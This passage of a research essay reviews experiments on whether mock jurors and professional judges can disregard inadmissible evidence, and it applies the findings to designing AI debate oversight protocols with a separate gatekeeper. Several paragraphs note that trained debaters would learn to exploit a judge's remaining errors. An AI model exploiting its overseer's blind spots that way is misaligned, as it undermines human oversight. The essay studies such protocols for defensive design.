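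The proposal deals only with errors in unknown places and leaves those in known places to other means, which could include admissibility rules. Suppose a judge answers 5% of questions wrongly, and four fifths of these errors occur when a debater appeals to an expert's reputation. If a gatekeeper removed those appeals and the judge then answered the affected questions correctly, the protocol would have to tolerate errors on only 1% of questions. Alice's task would be much easier, although she would lose any honest appeals to reputation that had helped her case.

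However, the 1% figure comes from debates held before the rule existed. Once debaters can no longer exploit the judge's respect for reputations, training will reward them for finding the judge's remaining errors, and the questions that reach the judge will change. Developers would have to train the debaters with the gatekeeper in place and measure the judge's error rate again.

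## Experiments with mock jurors told to disregard evidence

If fact-finders could disregard evidence on request, a separate gatekeeper would add little. Psychologists have studied whether people can do this since the 1950s, mostly with mock jurors, who are volunteers that read, hear or watch a fictional trial and then give a verdict. During the trial, inadmissible evidence comes out, and the fictional judge tells some of the volunteers to ignore it.

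In an early experiment at the University of Chicago, mock jurors in a car accident case learned that the defendant had insurance. Jurors who were told to disregard the insurance awarded higher damages than jurors who learned of it without any objection. Appeal courts usually presume that such instructions work, but they sometimes worry too that an instruction will backfire. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes the case of John Antonio Poole, who was sentenced to life without parole at eighteen. His lawyer did not object to an inadmissible statement by Poole's uncle. The appeal court excused the lawyer because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

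### What the studies show together

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in all. They found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and that an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the shift, whichever side the evidence favoured. They called the remaining effect small but "quite robust".

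For evidence that favoured the prosecution, mock jurors complied better with instructions to disregard it when the judge gave a reason related to its quality, such as that it was unreliable or hearsay. They complied less well when the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence had been obtained illegally. Compliance was also better when the judge gave a general reminder at the end of the trial to disregard anything ruled inadmissible. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the reason or the reminder.

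People have drawn opposite lessons from this work. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007), in *Criminological Highlights*, a University of Toronto research digest, said that an instruction to disregard evidence does not erase its impact and might even increase it. The legal scholar David Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), took the same analysis as confirmation that instructions work, though imperfectly. Both readings are consistent with instructions removing part of the evidence's effect.

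The studies behind the average also disagree a lot. Sklansky listed 33 published studies from 1959 to 2008. In some, jurors followed the instruction, in others they ignored it, and in a few it backfired. Hardly any specific result appeared twice, partly because psychologists seldom repeat each other's experiments exactly, and partly because the results usually differed when they did.

### Unreliable evidence and illegal evidence

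In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave mock jurors an incriminating wiretap recording that the judge then ruled inadmissible. They varied only the judge's reason. Some jurors heard that the recording was unreliable, and others that it was illegal. Sandberg and colleagues report that jurors given the legal reason voted guilty more often than those told the recording was unreliable.

Hougham (2011), in *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, describes Kassin and Sommers's just verdict hypothesis, which holds that jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so they use whatever they think will help. They will disregard an unreliable recording because it doesn't help. But a murder weapon found in the defendant's house during an illegal search is just as incriminating as one found with a warrant, so jurors have trouble disregarding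 it.

This supports the earlier distinction between a forged letter and a believable but illegally obtained confession. When a court excludes evidence on policy grounds, jurors usually have no reason to doubt it, so this kind of exclusion depends more on a separate gatekeeper.

Explaining the legal basis for excluding evidence doesn't reliably make jurors disregard it. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard hearsay whether or not the judge explained the legal basis. When the evidence was a previous conviction, they followed the instruction only if the judge gave no explanation. Explaining why the law excludes evidence is different from explaining why the evidence is poor, and may just give jurors more time to think about it.

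In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 junior college students one of three versions of a videotaped trial, containing inadmissible evidence for conviction, inadmissible evidence for acquittal, or neither. Jurors who heard the evidence for acquittal convicted less often than the others. Those who heard the evidence for conviction did not differ significantly from those who heard neither.

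Thompson and colleagues had no group that was free to use the evidence, so mock jurors may have seemed to disregard the evidence for conviction simply because it was unpersuasive. The results therefore don't establish that jurors disregard evidence against a defendant but not evidence in the defendant's favour. The experiment also varied whether the judge stressed the defendant's right to due process or the importance of an accurate verdict, and this made no difference. Under the just verdict hypothesis, jurors should have used the evidence more when the judge stressed accuracy, although a few words from a judge may not change what jurors care about.

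### A wiretap that jurors could not set aside

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, ran a larger set of experiments with 1,432 people in the United States. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence against Jason Wells, a fictional employee accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case contained six pieces of evidence for each side, and previous researchers had designed it to be ambiguous.

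The researchers expected a criminal record to make people more likely to convict and planned to test ways of reducing that bias, but they couldn't find it. They tried five versions of the evidence about Wells's past, ranging from a co-worker's account of an attempted break-in to a police officer's testimony that Wells had stolen a customer's bag on the same premises. Conviction rates ran from 47% to 61%, compared with 56% among people who heard nothing about his past. With about 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point shift in any one version. But the average across the five versions was slightly below 56%, so the results show no sign of a consistent effect that the study was too small to confirm.

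They then replaced the criminal record with an unauthorised wiretap in which Wells admitted taking the money. The percentages below are converted from the odds that Engel and colleagues report.

| What participants heard | Share who convicted |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, told that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
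| Wiretap, told that disregarding is hard and asked to make an effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, offered money to match the majority who never heard it | 75% |

The wiretap raised the mock jurors' conviction rate by 38 percentage points. A plain instruction to disregard it cut that increase by 12 points, to 26. Asking jurors to make an effort to disregard it removed about half of the effect. Explaining the constitutional violation worked no better than the plain instruction, as the just verdict hypothesis would predict, since nobody had called the recording unreliable.

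The groups in the table took part at different times, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference. In a version of the case that added a charge of arson, the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the wiretap or not, and hearing it raised the conviction rate from 53% to 95%.

The result for the paid group is harder to interpret. Participants could earn 50 cents by giving the same verdict as most people who had never heard the recording. Since 56% of those people convicted, the winning answer was "guilty", and if every participant had predicted it correctly, the group's conviction rate would have been 100%. The group's actual rate of 75% therefore doesn't measure how well money helps people put aside what they know. A better test would pay each group for matching the conviction rate of people who never heard the recording.

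Participants may also have overcorrected. When the inadmissible evidence was the co-worker's testimony about a conviction, people who were asked to make an effort convicted only about 40% of the time, compared with 56% of those who never heard the testimony. This difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If it is real, asking people to resist a bias they don't have can bias them in the opposite direction.

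### Four remedies tested together

Sandberg and colleagues looked for ways to make the standard instruction work better. In their fictional case, a man charged with second-degree murder for shooting someone in a bar fight claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old conviction.

In the first study, all 322 participants read about the conviction and the judge's instruction to disregard it. The researchers then added or left out each of four remedies at random, which produced 16 combinations:

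- The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had raised the conviction and suggested that its case must be weak.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- Participants committed themselves at the start to disregarding inadmissible evidence.
- Participants gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

In the first remedy, from a 1997 study by Steven Fein and colleagues, mock jurors who were suspicious of the motives behind a piece of evidence reached verdicts close to those of jurors who had never heard it. A trial judge can't raise this suspicion, because questioning one side's motives would be a ground for appeal, but the opposing debater in an AI debate could.

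None of the four remedies had a detectable effect alone, in pairs, or in groups of three. The only significant result was the interaction among all four (p = 0.030). The reported acquittal rate was 48% with no added remedy and 60% with all four, and a second study tested the four together.

The significant four-way interaction is weak support for the full package of remedies. The analysis tested 15 effects without correcting for their number. If the tests are independent, as the authors say, there is a 54% chance that at least one would be significant even if no remedy had any effect. The interaction also doesn't show whether the full package works better than the plain instruction. In standard effect coding, each remedy counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the four-way interaction multiplies the four numbers together. The product is +1 both when all four remedies are present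 and when all four are absent, so the interaction doesn't compare those two conditions with each other.

The second study compared four groups directly, with 624 new participants.

| Group | Participants | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the old conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| Saw it, no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Saw it, told to disregard it | 155 | 46.5% |
| Saw it, told to disregard it, all four remedies | 156 | 37.2% |

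The overall test found no significant difference among the groups (p = 0.371). The old conviction had no detectable effect. People who saw it without objection convicted only 1.2 percentage points more often than people who never saw it (p = 0.823). There was almost no effect for the standard instruction to remove, so the study can't show whether the instruction works. Sandberg and colleagues still write that the evidence shows once again that such instructions fail to protect defendants, though they concede that the missing effect of the conviction could explain their result.

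Their positive finding, the difference between the last two groups in the table, is significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction, but not on the ordinary two-tailed test (p = 0.098). They had predicted the direction in advance, which is the usual justification for a one-tailed test, but the result is still marginal. They also describe people who received only the instruction as 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

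Even if the difference is real, the package may not have helped people disregard the old conviction. People who received the package convicted less often than people who had never seen the conviction. One remedy in the package was an extra defence argument that the prosecution's case was weak, which could produce acquittals whether or not anyone was thinking about the conviction. The authors see "early promise" in the package but don't think it is ready for the courts.

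The federal rules treat a defendant's past crimes as a standard example of prejudicial evidence, but neither group of researchers in the two 2024 papers could show that past crimes affected verdicts. In a 1973 study at the London School of Economics, a past conviction increased guilty verdicts only if it was for a similar offence. A developer who borrows exclusions from the federal rules should therefore check that an item affects a particular judge's decisions before writing a rule against it.

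### Why jurors may fail to comply

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which call for different remedies. According to Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, people who try to suppress a thought while under mental strain can become more sensitive to it. Jurors are under strain because they have to follow the evidence, the arguments and the judge's directions at once. A doctoral thesis that Sandberg and colleagues cite found some support for this using a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words and the words' meanings can interfere. Participants under heavier mental load responded more strongly to the inadmissible evidence. If suppression is the main problem, jurors who have to remember a long number during the trial should comply less with an instruction to disregard evidence, whatever the judge's reason for the ruling.

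Reactance is a motive to recover a threatened freedom. On this account, jurors resent losing the right to consider all the evidence, so a stern instruction to disregard some of it should make them more likely to use it than a mild one would. Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery found this pattern in 1977. Their mock jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony unless the judge specifically admonished them to. But the reason given for excluding the testimony was that a police stakeout "did not legally extend to" anything the officer had seen the defendant do. Sklansky calls this reason bizarre and doubts that the result applies to instructions that make sense. A better test would vary the sternness of the instruction while giving every juror the same sensible reason.

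According to the just verdict hypothesis, jurors use evidence they were told to disregard because they believe it. The hypothesis predicts that their compliance should depend heavily on why the evidence was excluded and only slightly on their mental load.

Jurors may also struggle to disregard evidence because of how they put a case together. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) reviews research suggesting that people assemble evidence into a story as they hear it. To drop one item, jurors have to take the story apart, and inferences they drew from the item may survive even if they set the item itself aside. In one experiment the paper describes, participants read that either risk-takers or cautious people made the best firefighters, and explained why. They then learned that the researchers had invented the information, but many of its effects on their beliefs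 remained. If this is what happens to jurors, an item that ties the rest of the case together should be hardest to disregard, and a warning should work better before jurors hear the item than after.

Sklansky doubts that the story account makes it impossible for jurors to disregard evidence. Jurors revise their stories when a new witness contradicts an earlier one, so they may be able to remove an item of evidence in the same way.

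Some jurors may misunderstand or forget the instruction. In a 1995 experiment on a bank robbery, the judge told jurors to use the defendant's record "only to the extent it helps in determining the identity" of the robber. The instruction had no significant effect, and the researchers concluded that such instructions don't work. But a juror could follow this one exactly and still reason that a man who has robbed before probably robbed this bank. Researchers could distinguish confusion from unwillingness by asking jurors to restate the instruction and comparing the verdicts of jurors who restate it correctly with those of jurors who don't.

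Wilson and colleagues add an explanation based on the objection itself, not the judge's instruction. An objection interrupts the trial and also lets jurors infer that one side fears the testimony. To separate these effects, the researchers compared objections with random interruptions. Objections made jurors rely more on incriminating testimony, while random interruptions made them rely on it less, so the interruption alone can't explain the increase. Consistent with this, Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence gains influence when one side contests it and the judge then admits it.

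A gatekeeper who rules in private avoids most of these problems. Jurors who never learn of an item don't have to suppress the thought of it or revise their account of the case without it, and they have no order to resent. They also don't see how badly one side wanted to keep it out. In a debate protocol, the same reasoning favours removing a forbidden argument before the judge reads the transcript, instead of letting the opponent object to it there. It also favours leaving no visible gap, although the judge then can't take the gatekeeper's mistakes into account.

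### Whether deliberation helps

Most mock jurors decide alone, but real jurors have to defend their reasoning to each other. In a 1994 experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared to work completely for jurors who deliberated and only partly for those who didn't. Deliberation changed the jurors' verdicts but not their private beliefs about guilt. They seem to have still believed the evidence but accepted that they shouldn't act on it.

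Some studies ask mock jurors whether the defendant is guilty, and others ask how they would vote. The wording matters because a person who perfectly follows the instruction to disregard evidence could still answer "yes" to the first question and vote to acquit. The same problem could arise in oversight if a developer asks a judge which answer is true instead of which answer the admitted evidence supports.

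Other studies suggest that deliberation might help, because when someone mentions inadmissible evidence in the jury room, other jurors often remind them to set it aside. But Reid Hastie and colleagues, who observed this behaviour in 1983, warned that jurors who know researchers are watching may be unusually careful. In a 1994 study, an instruction to ignore inadmissible evidence that a dissenting juror had raised only drew attention to it. Steblay and colleagues had only four tests that measured verdicts after deliberation, which suggested a benefit but were too few to establish its size. A person who judges a debate alone gets no reminders from other jurors.

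### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Lawyers have long mocked instructions to disregard evidence. One appeal court compared them to throwing a skunk into the jury box and telling jurors not to smell it. Sklansky replies that such comparisons confuse forgetting with disregarding. Nobody can forget on command, but judges only ask jurors not to rely on the evidence, and all legal reasoning assumes that people can base a decision on some facts and leave others aside.

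He also argues that an imperfect instruction can still be useful. If a court fears that jurors will give an item too much weight, an instruction that reduces the weight may be enough. In the earlier worked example, though, an instruction to discount a weak item had to remove more than two thirds of the excess weight to beat exclusion. The wiretap figures aren't directly comparable, because the recording was strong evidence, but neither of the researchers' better instructions removed much more than half of its effect.

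Sklansky thinks that even a policy-based exclusion can work when jurors don't fully disregard the evidence. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence partly to discourage illegal searches, and police will have less reason to carry them out if the evidence loses most of its value at trial. On privileges, he similarly argues that people may still speak freely to their lawyers without a perfect guarantee of secrecy. This is a good defence of rules designed to influence future conduct, but it offers less to a defendant whom a jury convicts because of a remark it should never have heard.

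Sklansky thinks the experiments make instructions look worse than they are. Many gave confusing instructions or didn't let jurors deliberate. Researchers often took the absence of a significant effect as proof that an instruction did nothing, when the sample may have been too small to detect one. He also suspects selective publication, because most experimenters set out to show that inadmissible evidence biases jurors, and a study in which it doesn't looks like a failed experiment. Steblay and colleagues calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn their findings, and the numbers were large enough to suggest that the effects are real. But that calculation can't measure how much selective publication has exaggerated the size of the effects.

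Later authors have sometimes misreported favourable results too. The London study found that an instruction to disregard a past conviction completely removed its effect in both a rape case and a theft case. According to Sklansky, some later papers said that the instruction worked in only one of the cases, and others said that it had little or no effect.

Some experimenters compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence. Sklansky complains that these studies lack a proper control group, and likens them to testing a drug by comparing patients who took it with people who were never ill. He is right that the comparison can't show whether an instruction works. But it does measure how much the evidence still influences instructed jurors, which matters more to someone choosing between an instruction and a gatekeeper.

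Mock trials have other limits. In the second study by Sandberg and colleagues, participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes on the task, and the only check on their attention was a minimum time for each page. One participant reported having reasonable doubt but convicted anyway because the victim had died. But Sklansky notes that comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason, so artificiality alone is a poor reason to dismiss the results.

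A bigger problem with applying the numbers elsewhere is that researchers usually build cases that are close to a toss-up. One piece of evidence can change many verdicts in such a case, but few when the other evidence is overwhelming. The wiretap's 26-point residual influence therefore can't be used to estimate how often real juries go wrong. It may be more relevant to debate protocols, since developers intend them for questions the judge would find hard to settle alone.

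Sklansky argues for tolerating imperfect instructions partly because the main alternative, once jurors have heard something they shouldn't, is a mistrial, which means starting again with a new jury. Courts avoid mistrials because of the expense, although the US Supreme Court doesn't trust instructions to cure the harm from an involuntary confession. Starting again is much cheaper in AI oversight. A developer can remove the item from the transcript and give the edited transcript to another person, or to the same model in a fresh context, so there is less reason to accept whatever influence the item still has after an instruction to disregard it.

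## Experiments with professional judges who know what was excluded

Unlike mock jurors, who are amateurs given one instruction in one case, trial judges routinely rule on evidence, understand what the rules are for, and often have years of practice at disregarding inadmissible evidence. If that experience allows one person to both rule on evidence and find facts, a developer could look for expert judges instead of adding a separate gatekeeper.

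### The presumption about bench trials

US courts assume that judges' experience is enough to let them ignore inadmissible evidence. After a robbery in New York in 1973, a judge sitting without a jury convicted Jose Rivera and his wife but acquitted their friend, although the victim's testimony implicated all three. A federal appeal court suspected that the judge might have relied on something improper, such as the couple's failure to testify or damaging information from outside the trial. It ordered the state to explain the verdicts or retry Rivera. In Harris v. Rivera (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order. It reasoned that judges in bench trials routinely hear inadmissible evidence, and that courts presume they ignore it. The Court added that judges tell juries not to hold a defendant's silence against him, and "surely we must presume that they follow their own instructions"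 when they find the facts themselves.

State courts apply similar presumptions. In *People v. Santillana* (1989), a New York trial court presumed that a judge can ignore inadmissible evidence and limit admissible evidence to its proper uses, as jurors must under a limiting instruction.

The presumption has limits. In Moore v. United States (1976), the government argued that an error about evidence was probably harmless because a judge had tried the case without a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because the trial judge had "expressly relied upon the inadmissible evidence". But a judge who doesn't notice being influenced by such evidence won't mention it, which leaves an appeal court with little evidence of the influence.

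The presumption also affects how much inadmissible evidence judges hear. *Binding Hercules* (2023), a law review article, points out that the Federal Rules of Evidence formally apply in bench trials, although several of them seem written for jury trials. According to legal treatises that Wistrich and colleagues cite, judges sitting alone apply the rules less strictly in practice and let in more evidence.

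### Settlement demands as anchors

Wistrich and colleagues reasoned that judges should be more willing than jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence because they know why the law excludes it. But they thought judges might also do worse than jurors, because judges see more inadmissible material, may be overconfident about ignoring it, and usually decide alone. The researchers knew of only one earlier experiment on judges, published by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos in 1994. It found that inadmissible evidence of safety measures taken after an accident influenced judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults. In that experiment, however, another judge had made the ruling, and people may resist someone else's ruling more than their own.

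The new study recruited 265 state and federal judges at five training conferences. They read short descriptions of hypothetical cases and wrote their decisions anonymously. For each case, some judges read a version with a piece of inadmissible evidence and others read a version without it. No group was free to use the evidence, so the study measures only how much it still influenced judges who were supposed to disregard it.

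In one case, a schoolteacher had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to decide how much to award for his pain and the loss of the arm. Before the trial, the judge had led an unsuccessful settlement conference. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had offered at the conference to settle for $175,000, and others read that the teacher would not accept less than $10 million. Each group had its own control group, which read about the conference but saw no figure. Everyone also read a reminder that settlement talks are inadmissible.

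| Demand in the settlement talks | Judges | Average award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| No figure | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high demand nearly tripled it. A few very large awards inflate these averages, and the averages of the two control groups differed by almost $600,000 even though their cases were nearly identical. The medians, which better reflect the typical judge, fell by 17% after the low demand and rose by 43% after the high one. Both shifts were statistically significant on a test that uses only the ranking of the awards, so the outliers don't explain them.

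Psychologists call this anchoring. People estimating an uncertain number start from one they have recently seen and adjust too little. The judges may also have inferred something from the demands about how badly the teacher thought he had been hurt, but the rule on settlement talks forbids that inference too.

### Judges who made the ruling themselves

In the settlement case, the judges read in the materials that the talks were inadmissible. In four other cases, the judges had to rule on the disputed item themselves and then decide the case.

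The first was a contract dispute. A freelancer called Jones said the head of a film studio had promised him a producer credit over breakfast. A waitress thought she had overheard the promise. The studio head had since suffered a stroke and couldn't testify. The studio asked for a recording of Jones talking to a lawyer. The judge listened to it in private to decide whether the conversation was privileged, and heard Jones admit he had never asked for the credit.

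Another case concerned a student accused of sexual assault, who said that the woman had consented. The defence offered five witnesses to her sexual reputation, although Arizona law forbids such evidence. One witness described past behaviour that closely matched the defendant's account of the night, which made the evidence more persuasive than such evidence might usually be. In an earlier version, the prosecution's case was so weak that only 4 of 33 control judges convicted, so the researchers strengthened it to allow the evidence to change more verdicts.

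In the third case, a mechanic sought damages for pain and suffering after a faulty lawnmower or snowblower ruined his arm. The manufacturer wanted to reveal that the mechanic had once swindled elderly people out of their savings. His last conviction was fourteen years old, and the rules presume that convictions that old are inadmissible.

The last case went only to federal district judges. They had to sentence Kaiser for possessing methamphetamine, and the sentencing guidelines gave a range of 78 to 97 months. Kaiser had agreed to help the prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. He revealed that he had helped his cousin make the drug and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend had tried it for them. The prosecutors broke their promise and asked for an increase that would have raised the range to 151 to 188 months.

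| Item and outcome | Never saw it | Saw it and excluded it | Saw it and admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged recording: decided for Jones | 25 of 45 (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Sexual history: convicted | 27 of 55 (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Old fraud convictions: median award | $500,000 | $400,000 | $275,000 |
| Kaiser's disclosures: average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months | not reported |

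In all four cases, the judges who excluded the item still leaned toward the outcome it supported. The evidence is weakest for the fraud convictions (p = 0.075). The average award in that case was $778,000 in the control group and $685,000 among judges who excluded the convictions, but the second figure includes one award of $10 million. Without it, the average would be about $530,000.

In the first three cases, the judges who excluded the item did not differ significantly from those who admitted it. But only 12 or 13 judges admitted the item in each case, so the study could have detected only a very large difference, and the ruling may have had a smaller effect.

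Some judges seem to have recognised the problem. Several wrote on the contract questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew an extra box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

### Whether the judges who excluded evidence were different

The researchers decided which judges saw each item, but the judges chose their own rulings, so those who excluded an item may have differed from the control group in other ways. For example, judges who are strict about evidence might also demand more proof before convicting.

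One way around this is to compare the control group with every judge who saw the item, whatever they ruled. Only 28% of the judges who heard the recording decided for Jones, and only 17% of those who read about the sexual history convicted. These comparisons show the items changed decisions. But they include judges who thought they could use the evidence, so they don't show how well judges disregard evidence they have excluded.

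In the worst case, the judges' choices could account for almost all of the difference between the control judges and those who excluded the recording. A third of the judges who heard the recording ordered Jones to hand it over. Suppose that 15 of the 45 control judges would have done the same, and that all 15 decided for Jones. Of the other 30 control judges, 10 decided for him, or 33%, compared with 29% of the judges who excluded the recording. The same calculation for the sexual history leaves conviction rates of 30% among the control judges and 20% among those who excluded it.

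But the worst case is implausible, because the judges most willing to admit evidence against Jones would have to be the ones most inclined to favour him without it. The reverse seems more likely, and if so, the study underestimates the residual influence.

Kaiser's case avoids this selection problem. Twelve of the 13 control judges gave exactly 78 months. The other gave 60, which was below the guidelines, and the researchers left that judge out. No selection from the control group could have averaged more than 78 months, but the 13 judges who rejected the prosecutors' request averaged 85.9, and seven of them went above the minimum. The groups are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006). The request itself may have contributed by exposing the judges to a much longer sentence, as the $10 million demand exposed judges to a large number in the settlement case.

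Rejecting the request still protected Kaiser from most of the possible harm. It kept the guideline range at 78 to 97 months, so a judge who followed the guidelines could add at most 19 months. Accepting the request would have meant at least 151 months. Limiting the decisions a fact-finder can make is therefore a partial remedy when the fact-finder has already seen something they shouldn't have.

### Two cases in which judges succeeded

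Judges were much better at disregarding an illegally obtained confession. Someone had robbed a convenience store, and the police found a suspect whose car had a similar number plate. The cashier thought he sounded like the robber. On this evidence, 9 of 51 control judges (18%) convicted. The other 54 judges also read that the suspect had asked for a lawyer twice, that the police had continued to question him, and that he had then confessed. His written confession mentioned that he had dropped his mask and gun outside the store, a detail the police had not told him. Of these judges, 53 excluded the confession, and 11 of those 53 (21%) convicted. Since all but one judge excluded it, their choice of ruling can hardly explain the result.

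Mock jurors have been far worse at disregarding similar evidence. In Kassin and Sommers's wiretap experiment, 24% of mock jurors convicted without the recording, and 55% convicted when the judge excluded it as illegal. The professional judges' conviction rate rose by only 3 points. Because there were so few judges, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, from about −12 to +18 points. The result rules out an effect as large as the one on the mock jurors, but not a smaller one that would still matter to a defendant.

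The other success involved a police officer who thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a car parked outside a concert. Some judges decided whether to give him a warrant to search the car, and 11 of 46 (24%) did. Others read that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening. They decided whether to admit this evidence, and 13 of 47 (28%) did. Both groups had to apply the same legal test, whether the officer had probable cause before the search.

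This experiment tests whether knowing how incriminating an item is makes a judge more willing to admit it, so it concerns gatekeeping rather than fact-finding. Someone who both rules on evidence and decides the facts could fail this way too, by bending the ruling to suit the verdict they think is right.

In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) reported three more experiments with 900 state and federal judges, who again made similar rulings whether or not they knew what a search had found. But knowing the result seemed to distort the judges' estimates of what the search had been likely to find. They apparently kept this change in their beliefs from affecting their legal rulings.

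### Why judges succeeded in some cases and failed in others

Wistrich and colleagues tentatively suggest that judges are more careful when an appeal court is likely to check their work. In the two successes, the defendant could appeal a conviction or an unfavourable ruling on a search. In the other five cases, the evidence pushed judges towards decisions that nobody could appeal or that appeal courts seldom reverse. Both successes also involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take those rights more seriously than other rules, because they see no reason why judges would care less about the privilege between lawyer and client.

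This explanation fits all seven cases, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. Nobody could appeal a decision on an anonymous questionnaire, so the explanation holds only if the judges were following habits from their courts.

The researchers also offer a separate explanation for each success. Judges may have rules of thumb about searches, such as refusing to accept a police officer's vague claim of smelling drugs. A judge who applies such a rule doesn't need to estimate what the search would find, so a distorted estimate does little harm. The 2011 results fit this explanation well. In the robbery case, judges may have become more convinced of the defendant's guilt but demanded more certainty before convicting. If so, they compensated for the confession without disregarding it, and in another case they might compensate too much or too little.

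Perhaps judges are best at ignoring excluded evidence when they can answer a narrow question from the admitted evidence alone, such as whether a similar number plate and a familiar voice are enough for a conviction. No similar question settles how much a lost arm is worth. In the sexual assault case, the verdict depended on whom to believe, and the excluded evidence affected that judgment. Researchers could test this idea by keeping the confession but replacing the physical evidence with one disputed eyewitness. If the idea is right, judges should find the confession harder to ignore.

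Another possibility is that judges could have ignored the evidence but chose to use it, as the just verdict hypothesis says of jurors. A judge who heard Jones admit that he had never asked for the credit might have been unwilling to let him win. Wistrich and colleagues reply that this explains the settlement case poorly, since no obvious idea of justice calls for a smaller award after a low demand and a larger one after a high demand. It also explains the confession case poorly, because the confession was at least as convincing as the recording, yet judges convicted only slightly more often after reading it.

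More experience on the bench didn't appear to help judges disregard inadmissible evidence. The researchers tested this in six of the seven cases, all except Kaiser's, and a judge's years of service didn't significantly change the effect of the inadmissible item in any of them. All the participants were working judges, so we can learn little from this about how judges compare with novices. But the results don't support the idea that judges who lack this skill will acquire it with practice.

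### From questionnaires to real courts

Judges in real cases have more information, more time and more at stake than the judges in these experiments. The authors think this matters most for the two successes. A judge may find it harder to release a real robber who has confessed than to acquit an imaginary one. But judges in jury trials do exclude evidence on constitutional grounds when they know that doing so will destroy the prosecution's case.

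The results also come from US judges working under US rules. In Germany, Engel and colleagues note, the prosecutor routinely reads the defendant's criminal record aloud in court. German judges therefore hear openly some of what American judges would have to disregard, and the American results can't show how well German judges would follow an exclusion they seldom have to apply.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend dividing the work. Courts could assign two judges to each case, one to decide it and the other to handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and the two could swap roles in the next case. The drawback is that both judges have to learn the case. Wistrich and colleagues also prefer jury trials to bench trials, because a jury trial already divides the work between judge and jury. Leaving judges to withdraw when they feel influenced is less reliable, because they may not know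 which evidence they can ignore.

The paper adds that clear rules have an advantage over flexible standards when the same person rules on evidence and decides the case. If old convictions are admissible whenever they are useful enough, a lawyer has good reason to show one to the judge and argue for admitting it. Even if the argument fails, the judge who decides the case has seen the conviction. A flat ban gives the lawyer less reason to try.

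## Court systems and laboratories that divide the roles

Several court systems already separate rulings on evidence from fact-finding, roughly as Wistrich and colleagues recommend, and some forensic laboratories do something similar with their examiners. Nobody assigned real cases to these arrangements at random, so their effect on verdicts is hard to isolate. They provide better evidence about the drawbacks of dividing the roles and about how excluded material still reaches decision-makers.

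### Damaška and Schauer

The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška thought that exclusionary rules had more to do with the structure of the court than with distrust of jurors, which is how lawyers have often explained them. In *Of Hearsay and Its Analogues* (Damaška, 1992), he pointed out that restrictions on second-hand testimony also appeared in continental Europe. Fear of misleading amateurs can't explain those restrictions, because most fact-finders there were professional judges.

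When lay people sit on continental courts, they usually decide questions of law and fact together with professional judges. Damaška calls such a court unitary, and a court with a separate judge and jury bifurcated. If a unitary court excludes testimony during a trial, the people deciding the facts have already heard it and have to ignore it. Continental witnesses also begin by telling their story in their own words, so hearsay often comes out before anyone can object. But if someone removes the evidence before the trial and the judges never learn of it, a unitary court is no worse off than a bifurcated one.

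Damaška developed the argument in his 1997 book *Evidence Law Adrift*. *An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence* (Park, 1998) describes two other conditions that the book says support exclusionary rules. Traditional English trials were short, which left no time to find the person whose words a witness was repeating. The parties also chose the evidence, and a party may prefer a persuasive second-hand witness to a less impressive original one. Both conditions hold in a typical AI debate, whoever the judge is.

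Dividing a court makes it workable to exclude evidence, but doesn't determine which evidence to exclude. Gross (1998), in *Law in the Backwaters*, accepts most of Damaška's account but attributes much of the content of the American rules to historical accident. For example, the rules admit an excited remark by an unknown bystander but usually exclude a written report by a witness who is in court and can be questioned about it.

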